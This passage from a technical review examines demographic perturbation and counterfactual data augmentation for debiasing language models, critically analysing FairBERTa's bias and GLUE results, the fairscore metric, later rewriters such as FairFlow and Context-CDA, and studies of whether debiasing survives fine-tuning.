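This procedure does not guarantee balance. Suppose that "nurse" occurs in 100 passages, 90 with a female nurse and 10 with a male one. Whenever the algorithm picks the nurse, it must choose a different gender, and it chooses equally between the two that remain. The outcome depends on how often it picks the nurse rather than someone else in the passage:

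| How often the nurse is the one who changes | Female | Male | Non-binary or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| One passage in three | 62 | 22 | 17 |
| Two passages in three | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Every passage | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If the nurse is the only person in every passage, the stereotype reverses, and male nurses become nine times as common as female ones, but if the passages mention many other people, most of the original imbalance remains. The counts are equal only when the nurse's gender changes in two-thirds of the passages. Counterfactual substitution with a coin flip avoids this problem by leaving half of the documents unchanged on average.

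### Comparison with rule-based tools

Qian and colleagues compared the perturber with AugLy and TextFlint, two software toolkits that change demographic words by rule. They used BLEU, ROUGE-2 and edit distance to score how closely each system's output matched human rewrites. BLEU measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in pairs of words. Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the human version.

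| System | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

The perturber does best on all three measures. Human rewrites of the same passage, compared with each other, scored 92.9 on BLEU and 89.9 on ROUGE-2. Those scores come from different passages than the ones in the table.

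These scores don't measure how often a rewrite is correct. Most words should stay the same, so a program that returned the original passage could get a high score, and Qian and colleagues don't report a score for unchanged text. A single wrong pronoun may make a long passage nonsensical but barely lowers its score. The comparison also favours the perturber, because it was trained on the same kind of human rewrites that were used as the standard.

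More natural text does not necessarily produce a less biased model. Testing whether it does would require pretraining one model on text from the perturber and another on word-swapped text. Qian and colleagues compared FairBERTa only with models trained on ordinary text, but Trhlik and colleagues compared the two kinds of altered text in pretraining.

### Invented facts

PANDA includes a passage about Queen Victoria's life before her marriage. The perturber changes the queen to King Victor but leaves Prince Albert unchanged, so Albert is preparing to become the king's husband. Lu and colleagues' rule for named people would have kept Victoria as queen.

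Qian and colleagues defend the change by arguing that researchers have no strict obligation to reproduce the world exactly as it is, and could equally well write about a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. They accept that the method may not suit some uses, such as training a model to detect misinformation, and suggest using software that recognises real people and leaves them unchanged. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of gender bias in coreference, instead discarded any sentence that gave a historical figure the wrong gender. Human annotators checked each sentence, which would be impossible for a pretraining corpus.

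These changes probably do less harm if the perturber changes the name as well as every pronoun. The passage then describes a fictional King Victor, and the model has one fewer passage about Victoria. If the perturber changes the pronouns but keeps the name, the passage contradicts accurate passages about her. Two-sided CDA would at least keep the accurate original in the corpus alongside the altered copy, whereas this algorithm discards it.

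No published study seems to have tested factual recall in a model pretrained on perturbed text. GLUE would not reveal a loss of recall, because most of its tasks supply the text needed for the answer. Trhlik and colleagues tested their small models on grammar and general knowledge of how the world works, but not on facts about particular people.

The closest evidence comes from pretrained models that Xie and Lukasiewicz trained further on word-swapped Wikipedia. One question set covers where and when people were born and where they died. The correct answer was among BERT's ten most probable words 28.7% of the time before the extra training and 21.4% afterwards. For GPT-2, the figure rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. BERT improved on another question set, from 44.6% to 47.2%. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the improvements to the facts in Wikipedia. Each result comes from a single run with no unswapped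 control, so it is unclear whether the swaps caused BERT's decline. The results are also limited evidence about pretraining from scratch, where a model might never encounter the original passage.

### Harmless associations and awkward categories

The perturber weakens every association between a demographic group and its context, whether or not the association is harmful. Qian and colleagues say they started with this policy because it was the simplest and people disagree about which associations cause harm. They left more selective methods to later research. Weakening all associations can also remove useful knowledge. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that none of the existing bias-reduction methods it tested did well at preserving knowledge of real differences between groups.

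*The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) links lower task performance to swaps that ignore context, such as "He gets pregnant". A trained rewriter could in principle avoid such swaps, but PANDA's workers changed a person's gender and left references to the body unchanged. Qian and colleagues kept these examples to include transgender people, and say such examples are rare.

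A more selective approach needs people to decide when demographics matter. Demir and colleagues did this in 2026 through a policy written with domain experts. A language model applied the policy to about 2,500 pairs of chatbot prompts, labelling each pair by whether the demographic information should affect the answer. The method is intended for training chatbots after pretraining, and nobody has yet used it to select passages for pretraining.

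PANDA takes its racial groups from the US Census, which classifies people of Arab descent as white, though many dispute this. Workers also confused race with nationality, for instance by marking "Australian" as a racial term. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that any set of categories excludes some people.

PANDA groups "non-binary" with "unspecified" because English often uses "they" for both. In "every teacher loves their students", the teachers might be non-binary, or the writer might not know or care about their gender. "They" can also refer to several people, so the number of rewrites in this category doesn't show how often non-binary people appear. The merger can also change the meaning of a passage. In one example, the perturber was changing the word "people" and turned a question about how many people lived in Warsaw into one about how many women lived there.

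PANDA covers only English. Extending it to a language like Spanish would require collecting new human rewrites and handling the changes in grammatical agreement that Zmigrod and colleagues faced.

The perturber also changes only one attribute of one person at a time, so the method does little for groups defined by two attributes, such as older Asian women. Qian and colleagues point out that ordinary text rarely mentions all of a person's characteristics, so a rewriter would have to add them, which could make the text unnatural because writers usually mention race or age only when it is relevant. Tokpo and Calders object to changing one person at a time. In their example, a commander called Torii becomes a woman called Tara, but "he and his men" becomes "she and her men", so the soldiers stay male.

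### Later rewriters

Newer methods avoid the cost of human rewrites, but their developers have used them only to train task classifiers or small word embeddings, or to further train language models that were already pretrained. None of these developers has tested them in pretraining a large model.

Tokpo and Calders built the first of these in 2023. They swapped words using Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list, then used one language model to find words that looked out of place and another to replace them. They discarded texts whose gender had not changed and trained BART to convert the originals into the corrected versions. A second network penalised BART during training when its output kept the original gender.

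Their later system, FairFlow, starts from a single word pair, such as "she" and "he", rather than a ready-made list. It uses BERT's representations to find other gendered words and their counterparts. The rest of the process is similar, but without the second network.

Both studies tested the rewriters by training BERT to classify biographies by occupation and online comments by toxicity, with training data deliberately unbalanced by gender. They measured fluency as perplexity under GPT-2. The bias figures are the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified texts that belonged to the target category, where 0 is ideal.

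| Study and training text | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Bias, biographies | Bias, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, original | 56.6 | 100.8 | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| 2023, word list with names | 59.8 | 109.5 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 2023, trained rewriter | 59.7 | 92.8 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 2024, original | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0.133 | 0.120 |
| 2024, word list with names | 43.5 | 76.4 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
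| 2024, FairFlow | 39.9 | 64.0 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

Trained rewriters produced more fluent text than word lists, especially for the comments, but they did not reduce bias more overall. The two methods reduced bias almost equally on the biographies, and the word list reduced it more on the comments in both studies. FairFlow also succeeded in changing the gender of the comments only 70.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the word list. A version of FairFlow with a manually compiled list had the smallest gaps in the 2024 study, 0.044 and 0.005, so correcting the grammar may help when the word pairs are good.

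The comments had lower perplexity after rewriting than before, so the rewriters must have changed more than gender. The 2023 system once changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article", which has a different meaning. FairFlow can also alter facts. Given the pair "catholic" and "muslim", it changed a man's conversion to Roman Catholicism in 1579 into a conversion to Sunni Islam. Tokpo and Calders warn against using such text where accuracy is essential. They found that ChatGPT also wrote good counterfactuals, but it was too expensive to use on a large scale. It tended to leave the names of public figures unchanged, which may preserve facts better.

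Parihar and colleagues use a large language model more freely in their 2026 method, Context-CDA. They swap the gendered words by rule, then have Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, rephrase each sentence with more context. They generate several versions of each sentence and measure how much the meaning varies, using the probabilities of the smaller model they want to train. They discard the 30% of sentences with the most uncertain meaning and give the already trained smaller model extra training on the rest.

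| Model | StereoSet bias | StereoSet language modelling | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, ordinary CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA prevented most of the loss in language modelling. The differences in bias between the two kinds of swapped text are small. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, BERT's advantage of 1.5 points reflects a net change of about four sentence pairs. Parihar and colleagues did not train a model on Llama's rephrasings of unswapped sentences, so the better language modelling may come from the richer text and have little to do with how it handles gender.

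Rewriting a pretraining corpus this way would also take a lot of computation, because Llama-3-8B has about 20 times as many parameters as the perturber and Context-CDA generates several versions of each sentence. Qian and colleagues rejected T5 for the original perturber because it took 16 times as long to generate text as the model they chose, even though T5 scored slightly better on some measures.

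## FairBERTa's bias and accuracy results, 2022

Qian and colleagues concluded that FairBERTa, which they pretrained on text the perturber had rewritten, is fairer than RoBERTa and performs just as well. In their main tests, it scored better on gender with no large loss of accuracy, but the results for race and age were mixed. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, because the team seems to have pretrained only one model of each kind.

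### The four models

FairBERTa is a masked language model with the same architecture as RoBERTa Base. One version was trained on 16 GB of perturbed books and Wikipedia articles, and the other on a perturbed copy of RoBERTa's full 160 GB corpus, which also includes news and other web pages. The perturbed passages replaced the originals, so unlike two-sided CDA, this method kept the amount of text the same as RoBERTa's and created no near-identical pairs of sentences.

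The team pretrained an ordinary RoBERTa with the same settings for the 16GB comparison, but used the RoBERTa that Yinhan Liu and colleagues released in 2019 for the 160GB comparison. Other differences between the two projects, such as software or corpus preparation, could affect the 160GB results. The 16GB comparison is better controlled, but the 160GB models are the ones people would use.

The large FairBERTa trained for 500,000 steps, which took about three days on 256 graphics cards. The 16GB models trained for at most 100,000 steps, according to an appendix. They had a fifth of the steps and a tenth of the text, so they processed each passage about twice as many times. Differences between the large and 16GB models may therefore reflect the length of training as well as the amount of text.

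Qian and colleagues fine-tuned each model with five seeds but mention no repeated pretraining runs. That is a serious limitation for the bias results, since bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 ordinary BERT models of Sellam and colleagues.

The larger model is available for download as Meta's *FairBERTa* (2023). Its description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, says the rewritten passages were 512 tokens long, but the paper says 256. The perturber changes one person per passage, so it would have made about half as many changes with the longer passages.

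The team pretrained FairBERTa from scratch on text in which a perturber had changed people's gender, race and age. The gender changes included swapping men and women, as well as changing "he" and "she" to "they". *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which uses FairBERTa as one of five test models, incorrectly describes it as a version of BERT fine-tuned on text with "he" and "she" changed to "they".

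### Bias before fine-tuning

The team measured intrinsic bias with HolisticBias, WEAT/SEAT and CrowS-Pairs. The HolisticBias score is the percentage of descriptor pairs that show a significant difference, and the WEAT/SEAT score is the percentage of association tests that do, so lower is better for both. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
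|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT/SEAT, significant tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

FairBERTa is closer to the ideal in 10 of the 14 comparisons, further away in three and tied in one. It is better in all four gender comparisons, which makes sense because gendered words are common in English, so the perturber had many to change.

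Perturbation appeared to lower the HolisticBias gender score by 16.2 points with 16GB of text but by only 4.9 points with 160GB. The two FairBERTa models' scores differ by 15.8 points even though both models were trained on perturbed text, so another factor can change the score almost as much as perturbation appeared to at 16GB. That factor could be the amount or type of text, the length of training or the seed.

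HolisticBias uses a very large number of sentences, but its scores can still be unstable because each descriptor appears in many pairs. On an axis with 40 descriptors, for example, each descriptor belongs to 39 of the 780 pairs, or 5%. If a model stopped treating one descriptor differently from all the others, the score would fall by 5 points, about as much as the gender score fell at 160GB.

The number of significant pairs also depends on how much a model's probabilities vary across sentence templates. Greater variation makes the same average difference between two descriptors less likely to reach significance. A lower score can therefore come from noisier probabilities as well as from smaller differences between groups.

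The WEAT/SEAT percentages are consistent with a total of 30 tests. If that is right, the number of significant tests fell from 18 to 11 at 160GB and from 16 to 12 at 16GB. A preprint by Qian and colleagues gives a breakdown for their 16GB models, with slightly different totals. Significant gender tests fell from six to four and race tests from nine to five, while age stayed at two. The average effect size among the significant tests fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Both sets of results suggest less bias, but the tests share many of their words, so they aren't independent evidence. SEAT results also vary considerably between seeds.

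The CrowS-Pairs scores are easier to judge as numbers of sentence pairs:

| Category | Pairs | Net change at 16GB | Net change at 160GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 262 | 1 pair better | 9 pairs better |
| Race | 516 | no change | 19 pairs worse |
| Age | 87 | 11 pairs worse | 3 pairs better |

The gender improvement at 16GB amounts to a single pair. The race score worsened by 3.7 points at 160GB, but Aribandi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.7 points on the race pairs across BERT Base models that differed only in random seed. A change of this size in either direction is therefore weak evidence about the effect of perturbation.

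Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago" and "I am a child". That could explain why the age scores didn't improve, but not why two of them got worse. On CrowS-Pairs, the cause may be an unusual baseline, because the two RoBERTa models differ so much from each other. They scored 50.6 and 66.7, while both FairBERTa models scored 63.2, which looks much worse than the first and slightly better than the second.

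When both models are trained on 160GB of text, FairBERTa scores as less biased on race than RoBERTa on HolisticBias and WEAT/SEAT, but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. The team attributes part of this disagreement to errors in the CrowS-Pairs sentences and calls for more research on why bias tests disagree. They also warn readers not to take the name "FairBERTa" as proof that the model is fair.

### Accuracy on six GLUE tasks

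To test whether perturbation harms performance, the team fine-tuned all four models on six GLUE tasks. They searched over three learning rates and two batch sizes, trained with five seeds and reported the median score:

| Task | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | Difference | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.81 | 62.81 | +3.00 | 61.36 | 61.57 | +0.21 |
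| SST-2 | 93.92 | 92.66 | −1.26 | 93.50 | 94.61 | +1.11 |
| STS-B | 89.87 | 88.37 | −1.50 | 90.90 | 90.40 | −0.50 |
| QQP | 91.17 | 91.22 | +0.05 | 91.77 | 91.42 | −0.35 |
| RTE | 72.92 | 72.75 | −0.17 | 75.50 | 76.90 | +1.40 |
| QNLI | 91.89 | 92.13 | +0.24 | 92.70 | 92.99 | +0.29 |
| Average | 83.26 | 83.32 | +0.06 | 84.29 | 84.65 | +0.36 |

The averages are almost equal, and Qian and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. At 16GB, however, the averages are this close only when CoLA is included. Without it, FairBERTa averages 87.4 and RoBERTa averages 88.0.

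At 160GB, RTE contributes almost two-thirds of FairBERTa's lead, but the 1.4-point difference on RTE is only four questions. The paper reports an average gain of 0.75 points, but this covers only the four tasks on which FairBERTa did better, so it had to be positive. The average gain over all six tasks is 0.36 points.

These averages vary between the preprint and the published paper. Qian and colleagues report an average of 84.60 for the released 160GB RoBERTa in the preprint and 84.29 in the published paper. The pretrained model was the same, so the difference must come from fine-tuning or evaluation. This 0.31-point difference is almost as large as FairBERTa's 0.36-point lead. At 16GB, FairBERTa's lead was 0.66 points in the preprint and 0.06 in the published version.

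The preprint also includes models pretrained on 3GB of text, which the published paper leaves out. With 3GB, FairBERTa averaged 79.1 and RoBERTa 79.9. On most individual tasks, the gap between the two models shows no consistent pattern as the corpus grows. On CoLA, for example, FairBERTa was 1.9 points behind with 3GB, three points ahead with 16GB and almost level with 160GB. Its SST-2 score was higher than RoBERTa's with 3GB and 160GB but lower with 16GB.

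FairBERTa was behind at all three sizes only on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, by 0.8, 1.5 and 0.5 points. Training on perturbed text may make a model less sensitive to differences between people that affect a sentence's meaning, but three pairs of single models are not enough to establish this.

The team left out the other three GLUE tasks because they contain too few examples with demographic words. That is a good reason not to use them for measuring bias, but the team could still have used them to check whether FairBERTa had lost accuracy.

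An appendix gives results for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams. With 160GB of pretraining text, RoBERTa answered 74.3% correctly and FairBERTa 73.4%. The 0.9-point difference is about one standard error, given nearly 4,900 validation questions. With 16GB, FairBERTa scored 67.5% and RoBERTa 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four options. RoBERTa's fine-tuning must have failed, so the 43-point gap isn't evidence that perturbation helps.

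One of the extra bias tests is also unreliable at 16GB, because the 16GB RoBERTa had not learned to answer questions at all. The team took the models trained on RACE and tested them on BBQ, a dataset that measures whether question-answering systems rely on stereotypes. At 16GB, FairBERTa was 14 to 23 points more accurate than RoBERTa. At 160GB, it was 2.3 points less accurate on gender, 0.2 less accurate on race and 1.8 more accurate on age. In another test, which used Winogender sentences, all four models scored between 51.7% and 52.8%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

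Together, these results make it unlikely that perturbed pretraining lowers scores by several points at these sizes. They can't rule out a loss or gain of half a point.

### Fairtuning and the fairscore

Pretraining the large FairBERTa took roughly 18,000 GPU-hours, not counting rewriting the corpus. Qian and colleagues therefore also tested a less compute-intensive method they call fairtuning, which fine-tunes a model on task data that the perturber has rewritten. Each of their fine-tuning runs took between five and 45 minutes on eight GPUs, or at most six GPU-hours.

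Fairtuning is fine-tuning on a dataset in which the perturber has changed a demographic attribute of one person in each example that mentions anyone. Each rewritten example keeps the original label and replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size. For instance, the CoLA sentence "John arranged for himself to get the prize", labelled as acceptable English, becomes "Joanne arranged for herself to get the prize", with the same label.

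To measure bias after fine-tuning, the team introduced the fairscore. They run a classifier on each validation example, let the perturber rewrite the example, and run the classifier again. The fairscore is the percentage of predictions that change:

$$FS(f,X)=100\times\frac{|\{x\in X: f(x)\neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}$$

Here f is the classifier, X is the set of validation examples that contain demographic information, and x̃ is the perturber's version of example x. Changing the subject of a film review from a man to a woman shouldn't change how positive the review is, so the ideal score is 0. The measure needs separate categories, so the average covers five tasks and leaves out STS-B, whose answers are ratings on a scale.

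| Model | GLUE, ordinary fine-tuning | GLUE, fairtuning | Fairscore, ordinary fine-tuning | Fairscore, fairtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16GB | 83.26 | 82.37 | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16GB | 83.32 | 82.38 | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa, 160GB | 84.29 | 83.91 | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160GB | 84.65 | 84.09 | 3.57 | 3.19 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa has a lower fairscore than RoBERTa at both 16GB and 160GB. Fairtuning lowers the score for all four models, by an average of 0.84 points. At 160GB, it also removes almost all of FairBERTa's advantage, leaving scores of 3.23 and 3.19. At 16GB, FairBERTa still scores 0.69 points lower than RoBERTa, which the team describes as an additive effect of fairtuning and pretraining on perturbed text.

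With 160GB of pretraining data, fairtuning alone gave RoBERTa a better fairscore (3.23) than perturbed pretraining alone gave FairBERTa (3.57). But a developer has to repeat fairtuning for every task, whereas a model pretrained on perturbed text can be used for many.

Demographic perturbation also reduces accuracy somewhat. The average GLUE score fell for every model, by 0.9 points at 16GB and by 0.4 to 0.6 points at 160GB. Qian and colleagues don't consider this a real degradation. The losses are small but not random, since scores on CoLA and STS-B fell for all four models. CoLA scores also fell in all five comparisons in the preprint.

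Incorrect labels could explain both losses. CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and the perturber often corrects grammatical mistakes as it rewrites. If the perturber corrects an unacceptable sentence, the example keeps the label "unacceptable", and the model trains on a wrong label.

On STS-B, the problem would arise in sentence pairs that differ only in the person mentioned. If annotators gave a low similarity rating to "A man is playing a guitar" and "A woman is playing a guitar", and the perturber changed the woman to a man, the two sentences would become identical but keep the low rating. The team did not check how often either problem occurred in the training data.

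### How many predictions changed

The average fairscore weights the five tasks equally, although they differ greatly in size. The appendix lists the percentage of each validation set that the perturber changed, from 20.5% for QQP to 47% for RTE. Multiplying these percentages by the sizes of the sets gives the approximate number of examples behind each fairscore. For RTE, the reported scores fit a total of 124 examples, slightly fewer than this estimate.

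These are the numbers of changed predictions for the 160GB models:

| Task | Examples | RoBERTa | FairBERTa | RoBERTa, fairtuned | FairBERTa, fairtuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 476 | 33 | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| SST-2 | 196 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| QQP | about 8,290 | about 630 | about 460 | about 270 | about 240 |
| RTE | 124 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| QNLI | about 1,700 | about 37 | about 37 | about 28 | about 29 |

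After ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa's advantage in average fairscore at 160GB is 1.08 points. More than 60% of that comes from nine examples: five in CoLA, three in SST-2 and one in RTE. The rest comes from QQP, where about 170 fewer predictions changed. One changed prediction on RTE moves the average by 0.16 points, compared with 0.002 on QQP.

The additive effect at 16GB looks even weaker. Almost all of the 0.69-point gap between the two fairtuned models comes from ten sentences, six in CoLA and four in SST-2. On QQP, by far the largest task, the fairscores are 3.43 for RoBERTa and 3.34 for FairBERTa. On QNLI, the second largest, FairBERTa does slightly worse, at 1.94 to RoBERTa's 1.58.

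The QQP results after ordinary fine-tuning are the best evidence that an effect of perturbed pretraining survives fine-tuning. The difference of 170 predictions is about five standard errors, so it doesn't depend on which questions happened to be in the test. FairBERTa's QQP fairscore was also lower at every pretraining data size, by 1.3 points with 16GB, 2.0 points with 160GB and, in the preprint, 1.4 points with 3GB. Each comparison involves only one pretrained model of each kind, but the consistent direction across all three makes the evidence more convincing.

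Fairtuning had a larger effect on QQP, where it reduced the number of changed predictions by 40% to 58% in all four models. It never improved the fairscore on RTE. At 160GB, it raised the number of changed predictions on RTE from five to eight for RoBERTa and from four to eight for FairBERTa, though with so few examples these increases may be due to chance.

### Problems with the fairscore

A prediction can change because perturbation changed the correct answer. Qian and colleagues give the example of an RTE-style question about whether "John saw his uncle" follows from "John saw his aunt". It doesn't, but it does if the perturber changes "aunt" to "uncle". A classifier that answers both versions correctly would count as biased. If the correct answer changed in 3% of examples, a perfect classifier would have a fairscore of 3, close to the best averages in the study.

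The team asked an expert to label 25 rewritten examples from each of the five tasks. The expert agreed with the original label on all 25 for CoLA, SST-2 and RTE, but on only 21 for QNLI and 20 for QQP. Some of the disagreements came from labels that were wrong before the rewriting. Even so, the team advises some caution about the results for QQP, which has the clearest fairscore differences but the least reliable labels.

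The check is also too small to rule out wrong labels in the other tasks. Even if 11% of the labels had become wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The fairscores for CoLA are only 4% to 7%, so wrong labels could in principle account for all of them.

Two experts reviewed the perturber's output on 200 passages from PANDA. In 19.5% of cases, at least one expert judged that the perturber had wrongly left the text unchanged, and both agreed in 3.5%. In 20.0% of cases, at least one judged the rewrite incomplete or incorrect, and both agreed in 4.5%. If the perturber leaves an example unchanged, the classifier's prediction can't change either, which makes the classifier look less biased than it is. An incomplete rewrite makes the classifier look more biased than it is if a wrong pronoun changes the classifier's prediction.

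A more basic problem is that the team used the same perturber for training and testing. The perturber makes changes unrelated to fairness, such as correcting spelling, favouring certain names and sometimes writing "a Asian". A fairtuned model was already trained on text with these changes, but they are new to an ordinary RoBERTa at test time, so its predictions may change because the text is unfamiliar. FairBERTa also has an advantage over RoBERTa because all of its pretraining text went through the perturber.

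The size of this advantage is unknown. Calculating fairscores with human rewrites could measure it. PANDA already contains human rewrites of SST-2 film reviews, but the perturber was trained on many of them, so a fair test would need new ones. A rule-based tool could also produce the test rewrites, since none of the models were trained on its output. The intrinsic tests avoid this problem because they don't use the perturber, but their results for FairBERTa are less consistent.

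Qian and colleagues also don't report how often predictions change after edits unrelated to demographics. Classifiers sometimes change their answers after a trivial edit, such as replacing "car" with "vehicle". If 3% of predictions changed after edits like that, a fairscore of 4 would be little evidence of demographic bias.

The fairscore has to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gave every example the same label would have a perfect score of 0. It also doesn't show which group a change harms. The team describes it as a measure of equality, not equity, and warns against using it for some hate-speech classifiers. Under definitions that limit hate speech to attacks on minority groups, changing the target of an insult can legitimately change the label.

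## What fine-tuning, bias tests and accuracy benchmarks can show

In most experiments so far, training on text with swapped demographic terms lowered some of a pretrained model's bias scores and left its GLUE average about the same. These results matter little to the people a finished system classifies unless the improvement survives fine-tuning and the tests measure what their names suggest. Several groups have found reasons to doubt both conditions. Others doubt that a GLUE average would reveal any harm.

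### Classifiers built on the CDA models

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, ran the most direct test of fine-tuning. They took the BERT Large and ALBERT Large models that Webster and colleagues had pretrained on swapped text and fine-tuned them to predict people's professions from their biographies in the Bias-in-Bios dataset. They also tried adding swapped copies of the biographies to the fine-tuning data.

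The table gives two measures of bias, both ideally 0. The recognition gap is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession. The swap gap is the average change in the predicted probability when the researchers swap the gendered words in a test biography.

| Stage with swapped text | BERT, recognition gap | BERT, swap gap | ALBERT, recognition gap | ALBERT, swap gap |
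|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.138 | 0.060 |
| Pretraining only | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.142 | 0.063 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.121 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.115 | 0.011 |

Pretraining on swapped text had almost no effect by itself. Swapping the fine-tuning data cut the swap gap by more than 80%, but this measure favours that treatment, because the swapped data trains the classifier to give the same answer to both versions of a biography. The recognition gap fell much less, by 0.013 for BERT and 0.017 for ALBERT, and both reductions are smaller than the error margins of about 0.02 to 0.03.

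Tokpo and colleagues conclude that swapping in both pretraining and fine-tuning works best, but the extra gain from pretraining is only 0.006 for each model, well inside the margins. They also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic online comments, with inconsistent results. When the fine-tuning data was also swapped, pretraining on swapped text narrowed BERT's gap in false positives between comments about women and men from 0.065 to 0.038, but widened ALBERT's from 0.029 to 0.038.

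One possible explanation is that the pretrained models had never lost their stereotypes. To check, the team trained a simple classifier to tell female words from male ones using a model's internal representations, then applied it to words like "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences with no gendered words. If the model held no stereotypes, the classifier's predictions would match the stereotypes 50% of the time. They matched 78% of the time for ordinary BERT and 75% for the CDA version, so most of the stereotype information remained. For ALBERT, the figure fell from 83% to 63% with CDA. Yet ALBERT's profession classifier was no fairer than before, which suggests that training on the biographies was enough to teach the bias again.

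### How much the fine-tuning data contribute

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured how much of a classifier's bias comes from each stage of training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, after removing the pronouns. For each occupation, they divided the rate at which the classifier correctly identified people called "she" by the rate for people called "he".

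The researchers subtracted a gender direction from the pretrained model's representations, added random noise to its embeddings or, in the most drastic version, skipped pretraining and fine-tuned a network with random weights, which had no stereotypes to pass on. They did not test CDA. The random network was less accurate after fine-tuning (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but its pattern of bias across the occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the pretrained model. Subtracting the gender direction made just as little difference to bias. However strongly the researchers applied it, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon called "he" as one called "she".

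They then estimated both influences together in a regression. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. A change in the pretrained model as large as the one subtraction produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Steed and colleagues' second task supports the opposite view. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless mentions of 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Jewish". They then removed those terms from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's errors still followed their old pattern, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.09 for a model without pretraining. The bias here came from the pretraining text, and cleaning the task data did not remove it. This is probably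 the best argument for changing the pretraining corpus, although Steed and colleagues did not test that.

### A study that found transfer

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while reducing its bias, discarded the final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without further bias reduction. In the first stage, they either penalised the model for relying on listed words such as "Muslim" or trained it to prevent a second network from predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from its representations.

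Lower scores are better throughout this table. Each hate-speech score is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The "first stage" is the earlier fine-tuning.

| Second task and measure | No first stage | Ordinary first stage | First stage with bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, uneven false positives | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
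| Hate speech on Stormfront, uneven false positives | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxic language, false positives on African American English (%) | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Coreference, WinoBias gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The middle column is the control, in which the first stage of training included no bias reduction. For hate speech, about three-quarters of the improvement came from training on another hate-speech dataset first. The result for African American English is more convincing evidence for bias reduction, since the ordinary first stage changed almost nothing. In the only gender task, training on biographies first made the coreference system more biased, and bias reduction reversed only about half of that increase, so skipping the first stage would have left the system less biased.

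Jin and colleagues' result conflicts with the other two studies less than it seems to. In the hate-speech and toxicity experiments, their first stage penalised the same kind of error they later measured, and both stages used similar tasks. CDA instead changes general pronoun statistics, so any benefit to a profession classifier is indirect. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of findings compatible because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned before.

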